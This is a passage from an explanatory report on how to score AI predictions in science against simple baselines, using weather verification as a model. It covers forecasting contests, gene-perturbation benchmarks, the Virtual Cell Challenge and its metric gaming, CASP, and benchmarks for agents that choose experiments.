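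All the models in the study date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. SciPredict scores have a correlation of only 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test of knowledge and reasoning, so progress on general tests is at best a rough guide to progress in predicting experiments. A higher SciPredict score also doesn't by itself mean more informative confidence ratings. Gemini 3 Pro had the most correct answers of all the models, but its confidence ratings were the least informative of the three in the table above.

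### Forecasts of world events

AI systems have done much better at forecasting politics, business and other public events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which developers enter bots, programs that use language models to make forecasts. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares their scores with those of a team made up of the ten best bots:

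| Season | Bots' score relative to the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is proper. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means roughly that the bots gave 49% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times out of ten.

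The questions change every season, so comparing the bots with professionals accounts for seasons with easier questions, much as ECMWF's comparison with an unchanging model version accounts for easier weather. The comparison may slightly favor the bots because, at least in spring, their team consisted of the ten that had finished highest on the leaderboard, which depends partly on luck. In summer, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

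Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best language model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both people and AI systems.

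Matching the best human forecasters doesn't mean that the systems beat every baseline. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price can be read as a probability. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying the price is a baseline, like persistence in weather forecasting, but it is much harder to beat. The paper also reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to rescale it had risen, even though their underlying score hadn't changed.

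### Why might the two kinds of prediction differ?

Newer models explain only part of the difference. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with access to a news search, placed 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's spring 2026 cup. It also placed 33rd against the 54 people who answered most of the questions, so it was mostly beating casual participants. SciPredict tested the same model without a search. The model was right on 24% of the questions where it rated its confidence 4, and on 20% of those where it rated its confidence 5.

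The Metaculus contest requires probabilities and scores them with a proper score, so an overconfident bot loses points and its developer may lose prize money. SciPredict collected a rating out of 5 that had no effect on the result.

Developers who enter bots in forecasting contests also get frequent feedback. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a $50,000 tournament that repeats every four months and a smaller one that runs every two weeks. In spring 2026 the main tournament had 297 scored questions. A developer whose bot says 90% too often can find out within weeks and correct it. By contrast, each SciPredict question took specialists about 18 hours and cost about $830 to write and check, even though someone else had already done the experiment. At that rate, collecting the roughly 900 independent predictions needed to measure one frequency to within three percentage points would cost about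 $750,000.

Bots in the Metaculus contest can read current news, and many public events have a long history that can serve as climatology, such as Tesla's past deliveries. The SciPredict models had only a description of one experiment and what they had learned in training. The Metaculus contest also combines ten forecasters on each team, while SciPredict scored single answers from both models and people.

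None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so they can't show which factor matters most. Much of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because published experiments often test things that nobody could have predicted with confidence. The experts judged many of the questions hard to predict, giving 200 of the 405 a predictability rating of 1 or 2.

### Proposals for calibrating AI judgement in science

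Two proposals from 2026 use "calibration" to mean something broader than matching probabilities to frequencies. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) borrows the term from laboratory instruments, which chemists test on samples with known properties. The tester gives an AI system a set of laboratory results known to be sound, then a nearly identical set with one deliberate error. After the system evaluates the results, the tester says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong with them, and then asks for a line-by-line check.

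Testing a system on both flawed and sound results makes it possible to count misses and false alarms. A system that flagged every result as wrong would catch every error, and only the sound results would show that it couldn't tell the two apart.

Lavinda tried the method in six conversations with the free version of ChatGPT, which didn't show which model was answering. The system identified three of the five errors immediately and the other two after the remark about the teaching assistant. In one case it identified a mistake in the scale of the experiment but kept a wrong conclusion it had based on that mistake, so spotting an error and correcting the calculation need separate scores. It also raised unfounded doubts about the sound results, though it calculated their yield correctly.

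Three detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate of about 15% to 95%, and one sound case isn't enough to estimate a false alarm rate. Lavinda also judged the answers personally, knowing which results contained errors. The paper presents the trial as a demonstration of the method, and its author points out that measuring calibration would also require the system to state its confidence.

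In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) proposes that every scientific output from an AI system should state the strongest claim that the evidence supports, along with a stronger claim that it doesn't support. For example, a successful laboratory test supports the claim that a drug worked under the test conditions, but not that it is a proven treatment. Under this rule, FutureHouse could say that ripasudil, the drug Robin proposed for age-related blindness, had an effect in cell cultures, but would have to add that nobody had yet shown that it helps patients.

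Researchers could test whether claims worded in this way are more reliable by sorting an AI system's claims by strength, from "possible" to "demonstrated", and counting how many in each group held up when other laboratories tested them. The result would be a reliability diagram with words in place of percentages. Li's paper is a conceptual framework with only a simulated illustration, so this test still has to be done.

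## What happened when biologists compared AI predictions with simple baselines?

SciPredict compared language models with human experts but not with any simple method. Biologists have compared simple methods with another kind of AI system, which predicts how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn a gene down or up. Several well-known models predicted less accurately than a method that only adds two numbers, and biologists have argued about the reason since 2025.

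A human cell has about 20,000 genes and copies the active ones into RNA, so counting the RNA shows how active each gene is. In a perturbation experiment, researchers use the gene-editing technique CRISPR to turn a chosen gene down (a knockdown) or up in many cells, then count the RNA in each one. This usually changes the activity of other genes too. Testing every pair of genes would take about 200 million experiments, so biologists want a model that predicts the results of the experiments they can't run.

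### Seven models against simple arithmetic

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, which developers first train on general data, here the gene activity of millions of cells, and then adapt to particular tasks. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation had said their models could predict the effects of perturbations. The developers of scBERT, Geneformer and UCE had not, so the researchers added a linear step that converts those models' output into gene activity. The other two models were CPA and GEARS, the Stanford system.

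One test used K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which a laboratory had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this for five random splits. The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed activity across the 1,000 most active genes.

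The additive baseline adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and boosting gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 from boosting both. It uses no data on gene pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

Adding the separate effects of two genetic perturbations can't predict when their combined effect will differ from the sum, which is what a biologist would most like to know. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 cases, out of a possible 124,000, in which a gene's response to a pair of perturbations differed clearly from the sum. They then checked whether the models predicted differences from the sum in the same cases. No model did better than a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells.

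The "no change" baseline does well because the most common surprise is a shortfall, in which two effects in the same direction combine to less than their sum. Shortfalls were about four times as common as pairs of genes that reinforced each other. The baseline always predicts an effect of zero, so it falls furthest below the sum where the single effects are strong, and the shortfalls it predicts there are often correct. The deep-learning models also predicted mostly shortfalls. They rarely predicted reinforcement, and when they did they were usually wrong.

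In a test on single genes that the models had not seen perturbed, none of them consistently beat the average response in the training data or a simple linear model. The linear model describes each gene with ten numbers and fits a table of weights that links the perturbed gene to the responding ones. Each baseline has a rough counterpart in weather forecasting:

| Baseline | What it predicts | Weather counterpart |
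|---|---|---|
| No change | The activity of untreated cells | Persistence |
| Average response | The average over all training perturbations, whichever gene is next | Climatology |
| Additive | The sum of two measured effects | Extending a storm's current motion in a straight line |
| Linear model | The average response plus a correction fitted to past experiments | CLIPER5, the hurricane centre's statistical track model |

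Developers had compared their models with weaker baselines. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original tests seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene. A model could beat it just by learning the average response.

The same linear model did consistently win the single-gene test when it learned its description of the perturbed genes from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Learning from millions of unperturbed cells helped only slightly.

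The researchers asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes careless use of the models a less likely explanation for the results. They list as a limitation that they used only four datasets, which they chose from those that the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used.

### Were the scores at fault?

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) investigated why predicting the average earns high scores. Most of them work at Shift Bioscience, which develops such models and so had an interest in the answer. They identified two faults in the usual scores.

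One reason simple baselines can do better is that only a few genes respond to most perturbations. Suppose a knockdown changes 20 genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 0.02. A model that predicts all 20 changes, but with a typical error of 0.2 on every gene, has a mean squared error of 0.04. If only the 20 genes counted, the errors would be 1.00 for the first model and 0.04 for the second.

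The other fault comes from measuring change against untreated cells, because perturbed cells can differ from them in the same way whichever gene the researchers changed. Suppose every perturbation raises the same 100 genes out of 1,000 by one unit, and one knockdown also raises five others. The average response then has a correlation of 0.97 with that knockdown's real change, although it contains nothing specific to the knockdown. Hamill and Juras's islands had the same problem, because forecasters got credit for knowing a difference that everyone knows.

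Mejia and colleagues fix this by measuring changes from the average of all perturbed cells instead of from untreated ones. Viñas Torné and colleagues proposed the same reference in *Systema*, where they found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. Meteorologists do much the same when they score departures from climatology.

Because many genes don't respond to a perturbation, Mejia and colleagues weight each gene by how clearly it responded in the experiment. They calculate a t-score, which measures how clearly a gene's activity under this perturbation differs from its activity under the others. They then rescale the t-scores to run from 0 to 1 and square them, so a gene with a rescaled score of 0.1 gets a hundredth of the weight of the top-scoring gene.

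### A second experiment as the ceiling

The skill score measures how far a forecast gets from the baseline towards perfection. Predictions of gene activity can't be perfect because the measurements are noisy, so Mejia and colleagues estimated how well a repeat of the experiment would predict the original. They split the cells that had received the same perturbation into two random halves and used one half to predict the other. This "technical duplicate" is a positive control, a case that should score well if the test works.

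If the average response has an error of 0.54, a model 0.50 and the duplicate 0.40, the model has covered 7% of the distance from the average response to a perfect score, but 29% of the distance to the duplicate. If the duplicate scored no better than the average response, the score couldn't identify a good model.

The duplicate is a rather low ceiling, because a very good model could beat it, especially when there are few cells. If a gene's activity varies between cells with variance σ² and there are n cells, the average of each half has variance 2σ²/n, so the expected squared difference between the halves is 4σ²/n. A model that predicted the true average would have an expected squared error of σ²/n against the average of all n cells.

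*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, the same group's reply to the critics, covers 14 datasets and 13 scores and uses a refined positive control. Miller and colleagues call a score "well-calibrated" if it clearly separates good controls from uninformative ones. The term does not refer here to whether stated probabilities are right. They found that mean squared error and the correlation of changes from untreated cells often failed this test, while scores based on weights or ranks passed. On the scores that passed, deep-learning models beat linear models and baselines that predict the average response or no change.

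The reply answers part of the criticism. Its title refers to "uninformative" baselines, but for pairs of genes the hardest simple baseline to beat is the additive one, which uses real measurements of both genes. The reply reports that deep models beat it only in some cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also scored predictions by the correlation of changes and by errors on only the most responsive genes, and the additive baseline still performed best.

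Weighting genes by how they responded also recreates the forecaster's dilemma, because the weights depend on the outcome. If a gene has a 10% chance of rising by one unit and counts a hundred times more when it does, the prediction that scores best is a rise of 0.92 instead of 0.1. A model trained on such a score learns to forecast large changes in many genes that will not change. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, list a similar drawback of scoring only the most responsive genes, that the test then has no negative examples.

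Verifiers of extreme weather forecasts solved this by fixing thresholds before they knew the outcome. Biologists could fix the weights from earlier experiments, for example by giving more weight to genes that often respond to perturbations, but the score would then reflect less of what is unique to each perturbation.

### What the 2026 studies add

In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) scored the same models on the same data in two ways. The models predicted how a line of human leukaemia cells responds to drugs, using data on 14,026 compounds. They tested each model on compounds whose core structure it had not seen in training. One score gave more weight to genes whose activity varies little. The other, from a public contest, used the weights that Mejia and colleagues had proposed. The table converts their results for four of the six models into skill relative to the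 average response.

| | Weight on stable genes | Weight on genes that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on chemical structure | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Deep network | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Average of similar compounds | −1.0% | 5.3% |
| Average response | 0% | 0% |

The linear regression came first of the six on one score and fifth on the other, where the deep network came first. Bisht and Agarwal initially drew the usual conclusion that simple methods do better, then reversed it when they got the contest's official weights. But every model scored within 8% of the average response on both scores. Without a positive control, nobody can tell whether 8% is poor or close to the limit.

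They also checked the uncertainty estimates that one of their deep models produced for each gene. About 60% of its errors were within one predicted standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%, so it was slightly overconfident. A single correction factor, fitted on some of the data, raised this share to 68% on the rest. The model's average error rose steadily with its predicted uncertainty, from 0.15 for the most certain tenth of predictions to 0.43 for the least certain tenth. Unlike the language models in SciPredict, it gave users useful information about which predictions to trust.

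*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 scores. For perturbations of single genes not seen in training, the correlation between predicted and observed gene activity was above 0.95 on most datasets, and it was highest for perturbations with almost no effect. This correlation gives models credit for genes that stay the same, much as percentage correct gave Finley credit for days without tornadoes. When Li and colleagues instead scored predicted changes from untreated cells, scores were highest for perturbations with large effects.

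The foundation models' predictions in the study shrank towards the overall average, and scGPT's moved closer to it the longer it trained. Forecasts from machine-learning weather models trained on squared error become smooth in the same way. PerturbNet was better than the other models at identifying which genes respond to new perturbations, but no method's predictions transferred reliably from one cell type to another.

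The choice of test questions can also make a method look better than it is. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, tried a baseline that predicts each gene's most common outcome and ignores which gene the researchers perturbed. It was right 62–80% of the time on curated question sets, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data. Developers who compare a model with this baseline only on curated sets will misjudge both.

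Researchers have also started testing the scores themselves. *AmbiModBench* (2026) starts from the average response to 490 knockdowns and gradually mixes in more of an independent repeat of each experiment. A useful score should improve as the prediction gets closer to the real result. The benchmark also shuffles the genes in a prediction to check whether a score can detect when the right changes are assigned to the wrong genes.

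A recent review of such models, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models predict perturbations better than simple methods. The 2026 results support the narrower conclusion that deep models can learn something specific about a new perturbation that the average response lacks, and that the older scores often failed to detect this. The gains are small, though, and nobody has shown that the models reliably beat the best simple method, which is the test Murphy would have required.

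### A contest that entrants could game

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge to test models on experiments whose results nobody outside the institute had seen. For the 2025 contest, it knocked down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Entrants trained on 150 of the knockdowns and could test their predictions for another 50 on a public leaderboard. The final ranking depended on the remaining 100, which Arc planned to name a week before the deadline, according to BiopharmaTrend (2025). Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions and more than 300 made a final entry.

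Arc combined three scores:

- average absolute error over all genes
- how well a model identified the genes that responded
- discrimination, meaning whether the prediction for each knockdown was closer to its own real result than to those of other knockdowns

Arc measured each score against the average response. Almost every model had a larger absolute error than this baseline, and Arc scored any such result as zero, however large the error. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), a blog post written during the contest, reports that entrants then found they could multiply their scores several times over by stretching the variance of their predictions or changing the scale of the data. In some cases, random data treated this way scored better than the best models.

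An example using the discrimination score shows why stretching worked. Suppose knocking down gene A really changes two other genes by 3 and 1, and knocking down gene B changes them by 0.5 and −0.5. A model that predicts small changes gives 0.4 and 0.2 for A. The differences from A's real result add up to 3.4 and those from B's to 0.8, so the prediction looks like one for B. Multiplying the prediction by 100 changes the totals to 56 for A and 60 for B. The prediction is now closer to A's result, although it is far too large.

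This happens because, once a predicted change kp is larger than the real change t, the difference between them is:

|kp − t| = k|p| − t × (sign of p)

The first term is the same for every knockdown the prediction is compared with, so only the signs of the predicted changes affect the ranking. Absolute error should have penalised such predictions, but it couldn't lower a score that was already zero.

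Arc didn't want to change the rules during the contest, so it added a separate prize based on seven scores. Altos Labs won it with the best average rank among the 50 entries that had done best on the original three scores. The organisers accepted that the discrimination score depends on scale but argued that stretching predictions wasn't enough to win, since teams also had to identify the right genes. They concluded that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines on all scores, and that no single score captures quality.

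The winners, from the company BioMap, reported that purely AI-based methods didn't consistently beat statistical baselines, so they gave their network simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes a regression model that also did well.

The winning team's network predicted an average for each knockdown, and the team repeated this prediction many times because the scoring program required individual cells. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) shows that this copying distorts the results, because a statistical test treats the copies as separate cells with identical values, and even tiny predicted changes then look significant. Across eight methods and baselines on six datasets, the distortion was larger when the test covered more genes. Weather verifiers face a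 related problem when they count neighbouring grid points as independent cases.

### New cells in 2026

The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict the effects of gene knockdowns in six cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Arc gave them only the activity of the undisturbed cells and the names of the knocked-down genes, but they could train on any other data, including their own. Arc also replaced the first contest's three scores with six. Teams had two weeks to submit predictions after Arc released the final test set.

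DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the results, which Arc announced in November:

| Team | Score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines | 0.4399 | Its own perturbation data on over 200 cell lines |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, combined with earlier experiments |

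The next four teams were all within 0.012 of X-team, so Illumina's lead is large compared with the differences between the other leading teams. Illumina (2026) credits its perturbation data in the headline of its announcement. Since teams could use private data, the result is weaker evidence of whose method was best than the ranking suggests. FlowState's second place shows that careful work on public data can also produce a high-ranking entry.

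The five highest-ranked teams all started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to the new ones. Public data already covered 277 of the 300 test genes in K562 cells and 298 in two other cell lines. Copying those measurements is therefore the natural baseline for this contest, similar to a persistence forecast. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that models don't yet add much information to a direct measurement in another cell line.

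Arc's own analysis, as DeepTech深科技 describes it, supports the same conclusion. For the ten best models on the leaderboard, the predicted responses of different cell lines to the same knockdown had a similarity of 0.77–0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real responses. This may be partly because a model that has learned only what the cell lines have in common minimizes its squared error by predicting the same response for all of them. Measurement noise also makes real responses look less alike than they are. Arc could estimate the effect of the noise by splitting the cells from each experiment in half and comparing the halves.

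The models predicted that too many genes would respond. On the leaderboard data, a knockdown typically changed 22–44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changes and X-team's predicted 122–136. Even if Illumina's model found every real change, at least nine in ten of its predicted changes would be false alarms, and a biologist who followed them up in the laboratory would waste most of the effort.

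The ranking also depended on details that have little to do with biology. Arc found that the method a team used to turn predicted averages into individual cells could change its score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place. Among the 638 teams Arc analysed, leaderboard and final test results agreed well overall, but the order of the top 20 changed considerably, with FlowState moving from fifth to second. Small differences near the top of a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

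### CASP, the blind test of protein structures

CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, is the closest scientific counterpart to the daily scoring of weather forecasts. It has run every two years since 1994, which makes it older than either contest. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose three-dimensional shape they have just determined or expect to determine soon, and the laboratories hold back the result. The organisers publish only each protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks. Automatic servers have about three days to submit a predicted shape, and teams of people usually have about three weeks.

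Independent scientists who haven't competed in the category then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, seeing group numbers instead of names. They use standard scores, but they also look at the predictions, choose additional measures and write up their conclusions. Everyone meets afterwards to discuss the conclusions. Entrants can't easily game the formulas because they don't know exactly which ones the assessors will use. They also state how accurate they expect each part of a predicted shape to be, so the assessors can check whether that confidence was justified.

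The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of a protein's amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A perfect score is 100, but two experimental structures of the same protein would score about 90 against each other, so CASP has a ceiling like Mejia's technical duplicate. In the hardest category, the best group's median score was just under 60 in 2018, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median over all the proteins was 92.4.

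This result convinced biologists quickly because DeepMind had submitted its predictions before the shapes were public and other people had scored them. The laboratory of Andrei Lupas, one of the 2020 assessors, had failed for about ten years to work out the shape of one protein. Using the model from "group 427", which was DeepMind, his team solved it in half an hour.

AlphaFold 2 became the baseline once its code was public. DeepMind didn't enter the 2022 contest, but the organisers could compare teams' predictions with those of an unmodified copy of the program, much as weather services compare new models with ECMWF's.

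CASP tests predictions for about a hundred proteins every two years, so it gives less frequent feedback than weather forecasters get. A related project, CAMEO, tests prediction servers every week. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein shapes, publishes the sequences of new entries a few days before their shapes, and CAMEO collects predictions during those days.

The Virtual Cell Challenge also requires final predictions before the results are public. But Arc produces the test data, chooses the scores, ranks the entrants by formula and develops its own models. The public leaderboard also lets teams adjust their models to part of the test. CASP has no leaderboard during the contest, and its judges neither organised the experiments nor entered the category they judge.

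## Where does the comparison with weather forecasting break down?

CASP can work much like weather verification because laboratories determine protein shapes whether or not anyone predicts them. Most of an AI scientific assistant's output can be tested only if someone decides that an idea is worth an experiment and pays for it. Sometimes the assistant itself makes that decision.

### How many experiments does a comparison need?

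Suppose that 10% of one assistant's hypotheses hold up in the laboratory and 15% of another's. If researchers test n hypotheses from each, luck makes the gap between the two observed hit rates vary with a standard error of:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n] = √(0.2175 / n)

Researchers usually accept a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which luck alone produces one time in twenty. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of noticing a gap that exists. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.8 in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives:

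n = 2.8² × 0.2175 / 0.05² ≈ **682**

Comparing the two assistants therefore takes about 1,364 experiments. Bigger gaps need far fewer:

| True hit rates | Hypotheses to test per assistant |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 682 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |

The rain forecasts that Bickel and colleagues scored numbered about 18,000 a day. Even a verifier who counts a whole day of weather as one case, as Hamill did, collects 682 cases in less than two years without running an experiment.

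Researchers can save most of this work by asking every assistant for a probability on the same list of hypotheses, because each experiment then scores all of them. Suppose one hypothesis in five is correct, and an assistant can sort the list into two halves, one where each hypothesis has a 5% chance of being correct and one where each has a 35% chance. Its expected Brier score is 0.1375, against 0.16 for always saying 20%. By the same reasoning as above, applied to the difference between the two scores on each hypothesis, testing about 190 hypotheses gives an 80% chance of detecting this skill.

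A shared list only measures whether an assistant can tell good ideas from bad ones. Researchers still have to test the assistant's own proposals to find out whether they are good.

### Who decided what to test?

Few of the ideas from Google's AI co-scientist reach a laboratory. One of its agents compares hypotheses in pairs, often by staging a debate, and the winner gains points under the Elo system used in chess. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, reports that across 203 research goals these ratings rose the longer the system worked. It also notes that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth. The agent that compares the hypotheses uses the same language model, Gemini, as the agents that write them, so a rising rating means that Gemini preferred the later hypotheses to the earlier ones.

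Human experts also ranked the co-scientist's answers against those of three other AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But four equally good systems would average 2.5, and with 11 goals, chance commonly shifts an average by 0.3.

The laboratory tests are better evidence. Three of them dealt with single drugs or targets:

| Task | Tested | Worked |
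|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs for the same disease with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

"Worked" here means an effect on cells or on miniature livers grown in a dish. The team also tested seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, while in another they sometimes weakened them.

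The co-scientist's six successes in 11 tests don't account for the candidates that went untested. For the first task, it searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the researchers gave its 30 top-ranked candidates to cancer specialists, who picked five to test. Three of the five worked, but that 60% success rate reflects both the system's ranking and the specialists' choices. The system's own hit rate among its 30 candidates could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 25 untested drugs works, to 93%, if they all do.

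The definition of success also left room for choice. KIRA6, the one success in the second task, halved the growth of the most sensitive leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia control cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues see a possible treatment window in that 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 inhibited the control cells more strongly than it inhibited those lines. A verifier would want the team to say beforehand which cells would determine success.

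Testing a random sample of the rejected ideas would help a great deal. If the team had also tested five of the 25 leftover drugs, chosen at random, and one had worked, the best estimate for the whole list would have been 3 + 25 × 1/5 = 8 out of 30, or 27%. Testing a few drugs drawn at random from the 2,300 would have given a baseline, since some approved drugs kill cancer cells in a dish no matter who suggests them. The staff who measure the cells shouldn't know how each drug was chosen. Testing some low-ranked hypotheses would show whether the Elo ratings have any resolution.

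Results are selected a second time when people decide which ones to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI presented solutions to ten mathematical problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog (2026) that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. Anyone who rates a system by such announcements faces the forecaster's dilemma.

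OpenAI then improved its practice. When it released results on 372 open problems in October, it promised statistics on the problems attempted (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Leech and colleagues are still impressed by the October figure, and rightly so, because these were major open problems. But without the number attempted, readers couldn't tell whether the model solves one hard problem in ten or nearly all of them.

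### When the assistant picks the experiments

Weather forecasters don't choose the weather, but an assistant that chooses experiments influences the record used to judge it. It could earn a high hit rate by ordering only experiments that are almost sure to succeed. Verifiers therefore need to set which experiments it can choose from and how much it can spend, and also test it on cases it could not have ordered.

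*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) does this with data from published experiments. In each of its six campaigns, an AI agent starts with a few measurements, a list of designs it may order and a fixed budget. The agent orders a batch, receives the results from a simulated laboratory service, and uses them to choose the next batch. After three or four rounds it submits a program that predicts how good any design will be. In five campaigns the service returns measurements that scientists had already made, and in the propylene campaign it returns the output of a computer model of the catalyst.

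| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Designs on offer | Measurements allowed | Trials passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | Variants of an enzyme that cuts DNA or RNA | 20,000 | 384 | 8 |
| Biosensor | Sensors that respond selectively | 677 | 30 | 7 |
| Propylene | Catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 736 | 60 | 6 |
| Suzuki | The best conditions for a reaction that joins two molecules | 2,764 | 192 | 12 |
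| Oxygen evolution | Catalysts for a reaction that releases oxygen | 3,419 | 192 | 13 |
| Coercivity | Alloys that resist losing their magnetism | 604 | 64 | 5 |

An agent must clear two gates to pass a campaign. The discovery gate scores the designs the agent ordered, usually by counting those above a set quality. The learning gate scores how well the agent's program ranks designs the agent couldn't order, and gives most of the credit for putting the best ones near the top.

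Wen and Liu show why one gate isn't enough. In the Suzuki campaign, they gave a simple prediction program 192 of the best designs, far more than the discovery gate requires, and it still failed the learning gate. In the propylene campaign, the original study's optimisation method ranked unseen catalysts well enough to pass the learning gate but found too few good ones to pass the discovery gate.

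The baselines are strategies that ignore results. Some order designs at random or spread their orders evenly over the list, some order what the literature recommends, and others order nothing and only predict. Wen and Liu set the thresholds so that each of these fails at least 90% of the time when they redraw the data, while a reference solution that learns from its measurements passes both gates by at least 10%. In the biosensor campaign, 58 of the 677 designs are good enough to count. Ordering 30 designs at random would find two or three of them, and an agent needs to find 21.

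Knowledge from the literature can still be a shortcut. For the magnetic alloys, ordering the compositions closest to one that the literature points to finds 39 of the 60 best designs. Wen and Liu therefore score two regions of this campaign separately, and half the score comes from the region the agent covered worse.

They ran ten combinations of model and agent software three times on each of six campaigns, for 180 trials in total. Only 51 passed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 13 of its 18 trials (72%), one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (67%). With 13 passes out of 18, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%, and three attempts at the same campaign aren't really independent.

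The results for each gate are more informative about the agents than the totals are. Of the 129 failed trials, 29 failed only on discovery, 34 only on learning and 66 on both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 of its 18 trials and the discovery gate in five. In one nuclease trial it found 195 good enzymes, more than the 190 required, but many were near-copies. They covered 142 distinct families, and the gate requires 175.

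Random choice was a weak baseline. By the second round, even trials that later failed were finding good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random ordering would. A developer who reported only that ratio could make a failing agent look excellent.

A weather service would also want the agents compared with the best conventional method. The benchmark is less demanding, since its rules allow standard optimisation methods that learn from results to pass. The reference solution, an ordinary scripted strategy, passed 118 of the 138 repetitions (86%) that Wen and Liu ran with redrawn data or reordered lists. The comparison isn't fair, because they set the thresholds with this solution in mind. Even so, a 72% success rate is no evidence that a language model chooses experiments better than a good script.

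Recorded data also limit an agent to ordering designs that somebody has measured or that the computer model covers, so it cannot make a truly original choice. Wen and Liu plan a version that sends orders to a physical laboratory.

### What is the base rate for a discovery?

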